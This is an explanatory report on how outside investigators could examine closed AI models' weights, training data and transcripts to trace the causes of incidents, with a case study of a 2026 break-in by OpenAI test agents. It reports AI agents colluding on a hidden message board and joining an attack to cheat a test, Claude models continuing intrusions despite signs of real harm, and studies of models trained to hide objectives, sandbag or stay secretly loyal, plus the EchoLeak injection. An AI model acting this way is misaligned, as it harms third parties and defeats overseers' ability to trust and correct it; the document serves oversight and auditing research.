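# How independent investigators could examine proprietary AI model weights and training data

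## The evidence an AI developer holds and who may ask to see it

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. In training, software runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other material and adjusts the weights slightly at each step. Because no programmer writes the resulting behaviour as rules, the program code usually explains little when a model causes harm. Investigators looking for the cause therefore turn to the weights, the training material and the records of what the model did.

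Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and test. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed-weight model as one whose weights the developer has not released, so that others cannot freely copy or redistribute them. Customers use these models through an app, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). The developer's servers send back the output, but the company keeps everything used to produce it.

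In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could reconstruct roughly 17,600 automated actions from the evidence it held, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The records needed to investigate why the agents acted that way were on OpenAI's servers.

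### What the developer holds

Few dispute what evidence exists. The US government agency NTIA listed documentation, data, code and models as the minimum in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), and noted that commenters saw lack of access to these as a main barrier to accountability. OpenAI published a list in November 2026 that adds saved versions of the model, monitoring systems and conversations with staff (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

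The weights take up little storage space. Developers of closed models seldom say how many weights their models have, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Outsiders have no lawful way to get the weights except through the developer. Querying the model gives them little more than samples of its behaviour.

Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. Each is about as large as the final model, a long run can leave dozens, and customers see only the versions that go on sale. Earlier checkpoints matter because a model's behaviour changes during training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite measurements showing that during one phase of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be facing a test rose from 2% to over 20%. They also warn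 that a tendency to pursue a hidden goal can grow in mid-training and then stop showing, in which case tests on the final version would miss it.

Training data is everything a model learned from. The largest part is pre-training data, the text, code and images from which the model first learns to predict what comes next. Meta, which publishes such figures for its open-weight models, reported using more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Llama 3.1, or about 60 terabytes of text. Much of the raw material is on the public web, but only the developer knows which pages it used and which it filtered out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI's public description of how it acquires data a score of zero. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) compared six developers and found that the leading ones gave outsiders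 no training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

Human ratings are people's judgements about which of several outputs is better, and developers use them in later training to steer the model towards the preferred outputs. Meta gathered more than a million for Llama 2, which would take up gigabytes of storage at most. An outsider could hire new raters but could not recover the original ratings or the instructions the original raters worked from.

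In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The evidence consists of the tasks, the software environments in which the model attempts them, and the grading rules. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for one 2025 model, but the large US developers keep theirs private. This may be the most revealing evidence for an investigator, because if a model can fool the grader, training will reward it for doing so. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged its reviews did not catch some problematic environments before training.

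The model runs with a system prompt and safety filters. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, from a paragraph to dozens of pages long. Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, and users sometimes get a model to reveal others. Filters are separate programs, often small models of a few gigabytes, that screen inputs and outputs. Anyone can test what a filter blocks today, but only the developer can say what it flagged on the day of an incident.

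A transcript records the inputs, outputs and actions of one model run, along with the model's written reasoning if the developer keeps it. An ordinary chat is a few kilobytes, but agents produce far more text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in, each so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. A customer may have its own copy of the inputs and outputs, but often only the developer has the full written reasoning.

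Internal test results, monitoring reports and incident logs are ordinary company records. Companies publish some of them when they release a model. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a released model, but not on one the company uses only internally.

Much of what a developer's staff know isn't stored on any server. The people who run a safety system know which parts of it work badly and which written procedures nobody follows. An outsider can learn this only by asking them, and they may have reasons not to answer. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 after a dispute over their contact with an outside researcher. The company says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, but they dispute this.

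The developer does not hold all the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant, running on another company's model, begins steering clients to a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the assistant consulted, while the model's developer has the weights and training data. A regulator may have only the harmful outputs. The developer's files may not reveal that someone tampered with the firm's documents, and the firm's files will not reveal that someone poisoned the training data.

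### The information that explains an incident

Which items an investigator needs depends on the kind of cause at work. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the links into three kinds:

- System factors are already present when the agent starts work: training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
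- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions in it.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures in handling the job, from overlooking an input to carrying out a sound plan badly. The term implies nothing about a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of information to find out which of these applied. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including scaffolding. System documentation should include a log of changes for each version, and anyone rerunning the incident also needs access to the same model version and settings. Tool information covers which tools the agent could use, with whose permissions, and the tools' state before and after.

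They then match each item to the causes it can reveal. A user's prompt can reveal only contextual factors, and a change log only system factors. The model's written reasoning and actions can reveal all three kinds of cause, so transcripts are the natural first request. However, written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the answer.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant disclose private data. The public record showed that the malicious text got in and that the scaffolding did not stop it, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Those failures may well need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences to tell which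 one occurred.

Developers can also delete such records or never store them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which the companies normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs further investigation.

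### The holder's conflict of interest

The developer whose conduct is in question holds most of this evidence and decides what to keep, search and pass on. If it traces an incident to its own careless training decision, it has found evidence that could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. Voluntary outside reviews also have a selection problem, because developers may be more willing to commission one when they expect a good result.

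Even an honest engineer selecting the "relevant" transcripts will rely on the company's own theory of what went wrong, and a reviewer who sees only those transcripts will tend to confirm that theory.

The developer understands the system better than anyone else, so an investigation that excluded its engineers would probably go badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, together may have caused this. An outsider with only the weights would have struggled to form that hypothesis, let alone test it.

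But Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI either. In the Hugging Face case, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The developer's knowledge justifies including its engineers in an investigation, but not letting them decide its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, proposed that independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's summary, these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

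### Who may ask

Several kinds of outsider may want the same files for different reasons.

| Role | Purpose | Timing | Power to obtain evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the cause of a particular incident, without answering to the developer | After the incident | Whatever an agreement or a law provides |
| Auditor | Check a developer's practices against a standard | Usually on a schedule | A contract, sometimes with a legal duty on the developer to hire an auditor |
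| Pre-release evaluator | Measure a new model's abilities and safety | Shortly before release | A contract; the developer chooses what to share |
| Academic researcher | Produce general knowledge | Mostly after release | Little more than a customer's, unless the developer runs an access programme |
| Regulator | Enforce the law | Before or after harm | Legal demands, within the limits of a statute |
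| Party to a lawsuit | Prove or defeat a claim | After a dispute begins | Disclosure of relevant material under a court's rules |

Auditing a developer is different from investigating an incident, though people often confuse the two. A company can meet every requirement of a standard and still have an incident that nobody understands. Illinois's SB 315, for instance, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an audit is useful, but it would not explain why an agent acted as it did in a particular incident. An investigator's findings must also withstand hostile challenge before a court or regulator, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask for documented custody of the evidence and reproducible results.

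Pre-release evaluators get access earlier but usually see less. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it gave them early checkpoints, selected test results and versions with fewer safeguards. Academic researchers depend on the developer's goodwill. Harrington and Vermeulen describe companies as gatekeepers that can favour projects that suit their own priorities or pose less of a commercial threat.

These labels describe roles, and one organisation can hold several. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model as an evaluator in June 2026, and a few weeks later two of its staff were investigating the Hugging Face incident. California became a party to a lawsuit in November, when its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Legislators also ask questions. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley put 16 to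 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Recipients don't have to answer such questions unless they are subpoenaed.

### Four tests of independence

Almost every outside review is described as independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) specifies that independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and data. These requirements raise four practical questions.

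Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria, since a review that only checks measures the company has chosen will miss the same problems the company misses. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with METR falls short of this standard. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

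Who selects the evidence is probably the hardest test for an investigation of a closed model, and the most important, because a conclusion from a skewed sample can be wrong without anyone outside noticing. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, data or model access, never achieved more than partial independence.

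Apollo Research, another outside assessor at OpenAI, ran into the same difficulty within weeks of starting. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends a modest safeguard that would help whichever side is right, which is for regulators to accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

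An assessor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. Refusing fees still leaves some dependence, because the developer controls access to a closed model and experiments on it cost money. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading companies pool money in a common assessment fund. This would make assessors less dependent on any one company, though the industry would still be paying them.

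Evaluators differ in how much control they have over what they publish. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it has released reports independently of the developers. Some redaction is reasonable because a report can contain details that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove only sensitive information, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator state whether any cut affects the conclusions.

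## Levels of access and what each can establish about a cause

A fully independent investigator can still learn little if the developer only lets them chat with the model. Outside reviewers had roughly this level of access when Casper, Kolt and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Some in the industry thought it was enough. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs.

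### Four levels of access

Casper and colleagues took three of their terms from software testing and added a fourth:

- Black-box access means choosing inputs, sending them to the model and studying the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, most often its output probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. An ordinary user sees only the token drawn, but someone with grey-box access also sees how likely the alternatives were.
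- White-box access means full access to the model itself. Someone with it can read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. They can compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a weight or a part of the input changed slightly. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on new examples.
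- Outside-the-box access covers material about how the developer made and used the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, logs and internal test results. Most of the work here is reading and searching.

Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both, as Brundage and colleagues note, but outside-the-box access is separate. A litigant might receive a million documents without ever running the model, and a researcher might have the weights without knowing what data they were trained on.

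Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any computation on the model, including fine-tuning, through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. For most questions about a cause, this is as good as having a copy of the weights.

Other writers define these levels differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and tool records available to a company that runs someone else's model, and Brundage and colleagues class custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access. In a contract, "grey-box access" could therefore mean output probabilities or server logs, so the contract should list the operations it permits.

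The information and time evaluators get matter as well as their depth of access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three grades of access, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Most outsiders are still near the bottom of that scale, and Brundage and colleagues describe deeper access as highly limited.

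Cen and Alur (2024) put more weight on querying. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they compare the kinds of access as sources of evidence and conclude that black-box access should be the minimum, because a system's response to a query is always an example of its behaviour, whereas a suspicious document in the training data may never have influenced any output.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much further access the auditor needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the system complies with the law, and whoever disputes it carries the burden of proof. The auditor then sets an acceptable rate of false alarms and works out what evidence would be enough to reject the presumption, which determines what access to request.

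They accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident. Any answers would then come from a different model than the one involved.

### A dangerous dose with four possible causes

Suppose a health chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. The transcript is genuine and nobody disputes the harm. At least four explanations fit these facts, and each makes different predictions.

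| Possible cause | What the investigator should find if it is right | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A changed system prompt | The same model gives the dangerous dose with the new prompt and the safe dose with the old one | Both prompts, the change log, and queries with either prompt |
| Bad fine-tuning data | The data contain wrong doses; the error appears after fine-tuning, and goes away if the developer repeats it without those examples | The data, the checkpoints and the ability to fine-tune |
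| A faulty reward | The error grows during reinforcement learning and affects other drugs; the grader prefers a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one | Checkpoints, tasks and the grader |
| A serving bug (a fault in the software that runs the model for customers) | The same weights give the safe dose on software known to work; errors cluster on certain machines or dates | Server logs, the recorded input and a second way to run the same weights |

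A sensible investigator would start with the prompt because it is the easiest thing to check. Someone may have used it to tell the model to give a direct figure instead of sending users to a pharmacist. Rerunning the conversation with each prompt would show whether that instruction was the cause, without requiring access to the weights.

Bad data and a faulty reward are harder to tell apart, because both leave the fault in the weights and an outsider querying the final model would see the same wrong dose. If somebody misplaced a decimal point in a set of example answers, searching the training data for the drug's name should find the error. If the grader favoured confident answers, the search may find no document with the wrong dose. The investigator would then need to give the grader a safe, hedged answer and a dangerous, confident one and compare the scores.

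Repeating the training without the suspected cause comes closest to proof. This is often feasible for fine-tuning but seldom for pre-training, which could take months on thousands of chips. Other methods need less computation and estimate which training examples contributed most to an output, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators should treat the results as indicators of a cause, since in large models they are approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

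If the cause is a bug in the serving software, the weights are fine. An investigator who ran a copy of them elsewhere on working software would get the right dose every time, and might wrongly conclude that the user had made up the error.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to keep open the possibility that a harmful answer had no special cause and that the model was working as designed. To judge this, investigators need to know how often earlier versions of the model made the same mistake.

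In the example of the financial firm's assistant, the three parties reach different conclusions about the same incident. The model's developer links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a corrupted document in its own files does not reproduce the behaviour, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the harm was systematic but cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or its inputs. These confidence levels are illustrative rather than measured, but their order seems right.

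### Rare faults and the limits of querying

All of this is much easier if the error is common enough to reproduce. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous dose once in 10,000 runs. The chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, that figure has to fall to 5%, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 runs. After 10,000 runs there would still be a 37% chance of having seen nothing.

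For short questions, 30,000 runs is affordable. If each run is a long agent task that costs $10, the runs cost $300,000 in total, and the investigator can expect about three examples of the error. Comparing causes takes far more runs. A standard statistical test would need roughly 235,000 runs with each prompt to show that a new system prompt doubled the error rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level).

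The formula also assumes that the investigator's queries resemble the ones that trigger the fault. If the error occurs only when the user mentions a certain second drug, and the investigator never mentions it, more runs won't reveal the error. Casper and colleagues make a similar point in a central complaint about black-box testing, which is that there are too many possible inputs to cover, so testers guess which ones are relevant. They add that querying doesn't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately. For example, if a safety filter usually catches the dangerous dose, an outsider can't easily tell whether a failure lies in the filter or the model.

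Other kinds of access can shrink the problem a lot. With the original transcript, the investigator can rerun that exact conversation, in which the error may be far more common than one in 10,000. With output probabilities, a single run up to the point where the model states the dose will show whether the dangerous figure had a probability of 0.0001. (This works for one wording at a time. The model could arrive at the same wrong dose by many different sentences.)

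Whether an auditor gains more from extra queries or from deeper access can depend on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how far inside the target they could see. More queries helped much more than internal access when the auditors estimated how differently simple classifiers treated two groups of people, as expected, because the answer is an average of outputs. Internal access mattered more when the task was to detect lies by four language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations did slightly better on average than one with 3,000 transcripts and no activations.

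Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect when a developer returned the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the final output did no better than chance, however many queries they had, while those with access to internal layers did better. The models were tiny, with five input features each, so the exact scores mean little for a chatbot. But the result suggests that investigators who query a server the developer controls might not detect this kind of substitution.

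### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other people try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in a reward model, the program that scores outputs during training. The model showed dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, all of which came from exploiting those errors. The researchers also trained it not to reveal that it was doing this.

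Four teams who knew none of this had to work out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had access to the weights and the training data. Goyal and colleagues describe the team that failed as having only API access.

Deep access probably made the difference, but only one team went without it, and that team may just have been unlucky. It also lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the data.

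Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can start AI agents afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools (methods for working out what a model's internal numbers represent) and search the training data solved the same game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised this to 42%. Both interpretability and the data search were key to winning.

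Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a later rerun in which auditors could examine the model's internals but not its training data. According to the paper, earlier interpretability tools had worked by leading the auditor to the incriminating training data. Without that data, agents using those tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. A new tool that turns activations into English descriptions raised this to between 12% and 15%. Access to a model's internals can therefore partly replace access to its training data, but an investigator who had to rely on the internals would usually have failed.

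AuditBench is the strongest evidence against the value of white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and gave an AI investigator one of 13 sets of tools, with 16 attempts per model. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The three best tools, in which a second AI wrote many varied prompts for the target, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without internal access. White-box tools helped on some models, made no difference on others and slightly reduced success on those trained most thoroughly not to confess.

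Part of the explanation is that the investigator used its tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy results distracted it from lines of questioning that would have worked, and that it often failed to form the right hypothesis even when it had the evidence. More importantly for incident investigation, the task in AuditBench was to identify what a model does, not where in training the behaviour came from. After a dangerous dose, investigators already know what the model did and need to find out why.

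Deeper access does not guarantee that investigators will even find the behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They classified one model in five correctly using transcripts, prompts and readings of activations, and two in five once they could also fine-tune the models. Much of the difficulty came from harmless quirks that the other team had planted to look suspicious in transcripts. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which produced false alarms.

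Concealment seems to account for much of the difficulty. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the models had no training in concealment, and a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested a better-hidden fault. A standard set of black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured, while an AI reading a small sample of the training data flagged some of the bad examples.

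Researchers implanted all these faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with how the behaviour was implanted, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. An investigator of a real incident can work back from a known harm and date, but the incident may not have a single cause.

### Does finding the cause require weights and training data?

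People who want deep access for investigators usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Different causes can produce the same harmful output.
2. Transcripts, prompts and logs do not always separate those causes.
3. The weights, checkpoints and training data contain evidence that does.
4. Investigators can extract that evidence with the tools they have.
5. So finding the cause of some incidents requires access to weights and training data.

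The dose example is enough to establish that different causes can look alike. The rest is open to dispute.

Not every investigation needs the weights, because transcripts and other records often suffice. If an agent followed malicious instructions on a web page, the transcript will probably contain the page, and if a new prompt made Grok bring up South Africa, the change log will contain the prompt. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went ahead although the investigators could not query the main model involved.

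A transcript records one run. An investigator can learn from it that a model took a shortcut, and perhaps what reasoning it wrote down at the time, but not why training produced a model that takes shortcuts. The written reasoning may also leave out something important. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, it found signs in the activations 16% of the time that the model was treating the situation as a test, though the model never wrote this down. Nobody can check such readings against a known truth, so the figure is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, an investigator who relied on transcripts would misjudge how the model behaves outside tests.

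The best support for the claim that internals and data contain the missing evidence comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to questions written in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of the model's activations and found references to the other language well before the model wrote any of it. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The transcripts showed the fault, but an outsider could not have found this explanation by querying the model.

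Investigators can examine training data without reading all of it. They can search for a drug's name, have an AI read samples, or begin with the fine-tuning data, which are far smaller. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 85,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1. The common objection that training data are too large to read has more force when there is nothing specific to search for. Anthropic concedes that the responsible data may be extremely rare, or that no particular data may be responsible, and Lamerton and Roger caution that a careful attacker could craft data that pass such checks.

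The weakest premise is that investigators can already extract the evidence. Interpretability is still immature. In the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, one copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, but a description that allows a close match can still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this training does not require a description to rule out rival accounts, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that it does not penalise false additions.

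These problems have appeared in tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool invents details, though these usually fit the general theme of the text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but found that longer training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. Simpler methods have trouble too. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained to detect but only 0.67 on new kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

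A court would therefore be wrong to accept a description of an activation as proof of a cause. Such a description can still provide very useful leads if someone confirms them independently, as happened with the mistranslated data. Many uses of white-box access don't involve interpretability. Investigators can run ordinary experiments, such as comparing two checkpoints or fine-tuning an earlier one without the suspect examples, and anyone can read the resulting outputs. Preserved checkpoints can also be examined years later with better tools.

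The last objection, that weights are of little use without the developer's software, is largely correct. Two terabytes of weights would have to run across many specialised chips, with the right code to connect them. Even then the incident might not recur, because a faithful rerun can depend on many other things. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list includes the inference settings, the random seed, the state of the agent's tools and the routing between models. If a serving bug caused the incident, the fault is in the developer's software.

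However, this objection applies to giving investigators a copy of the weights, which they rarely need. They need to run experiments on the right version of the model, in the developer's own environment, with access to the logs and training data. This requires more work from the developer's engineers than providing a copy would, but it allows the weights to stay on the developer's systems.

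## Access by agreement: the 2026 investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Negotiated access is access that a developer gives an outsider voluntarily, without a law or court order requiring it. The agreement sets which records the outsider can read, whom they can question, how long they have and what they can publish. No developer has to sign a contract, and one that does must honor it but can refuse anything the contract doesn't cover.

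Evaluators already worked this way before the incidents of 2026. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR tried the same approach on a particular incident, with three outsiders working inside the company whose agents were responsible.

### Six days at OpenAI

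On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate AI agents' behaviour after an incident. The next day, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI's premises that evening with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract.

They had planned to spend two days there. Their first report to OpenAI raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted gaps in the data, so OpenAI invited them back for another two days in mid-August and gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

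Wijk and colleagues published their findings on August 26. They estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work in isolation, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated cybersecurity test would score them, so they could cheat on it.

The agreement covered seven questions:

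- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing
- what prompts and instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- what reasoning they gave, and how it changed
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated, and how
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

The first six questions closely follow METR's July proposal. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was worth asking. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test cannot be broken in the way the instructions require, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given these impossible tasks.

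But a faulty test is also a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than faulty training, and the agreement left out METR's proposed question about how the behaviour arose during training and how to address it. It also omitted METR's questions about whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The two sides agreed not to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

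OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said it started the period when a model first gained administrator access to an internal system and ended it with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI wiped the system that hosted the messages. For the rest of that earlier period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

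The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many accepted assignments from agents they had just encountered. Testing this explanation, for instance by comparing checkpoints from before and after that training, was out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The published report therefore describes in great detail what the agents did but gives little indication of why training produced a model that would do it.

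### The model nobody could query

About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because after the incident it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted access.

That is a defensible precaution with a model that has just taken part in a large hack, and an encrypted model can presumably be run again later. In the meantime, the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote at the time.

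Anthropic's experience the same summer shows how badly this can go wrong. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, and it said the models appeared to have believed that their targets were simulated, as their written reasoning repeatedly stated. Anthropic later edited the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. When Claude Mythos 5 received clearer signs that its targets were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task, and regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

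Nobody has published a similar experiment on OpenAI's research model. Wijk and colleagues may well be right about its agents' motives, but they relied on the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July, and they call their own answers preliminary.

### How a better sample changed the findings

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it used a much simpler rule and supplied every run of the test between July 7 and July 13 that matched a search for the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set.

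A sample chosen for signs of an attack will consist mostly of attackers, so it cannot show how many agents stayed out. With the larger set, the investigators could calculate what share of agents joined. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that they had misunderstood a name that kept appearing in the messages. They had taken it for a phase of one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published account might have missed one of the main organisers.

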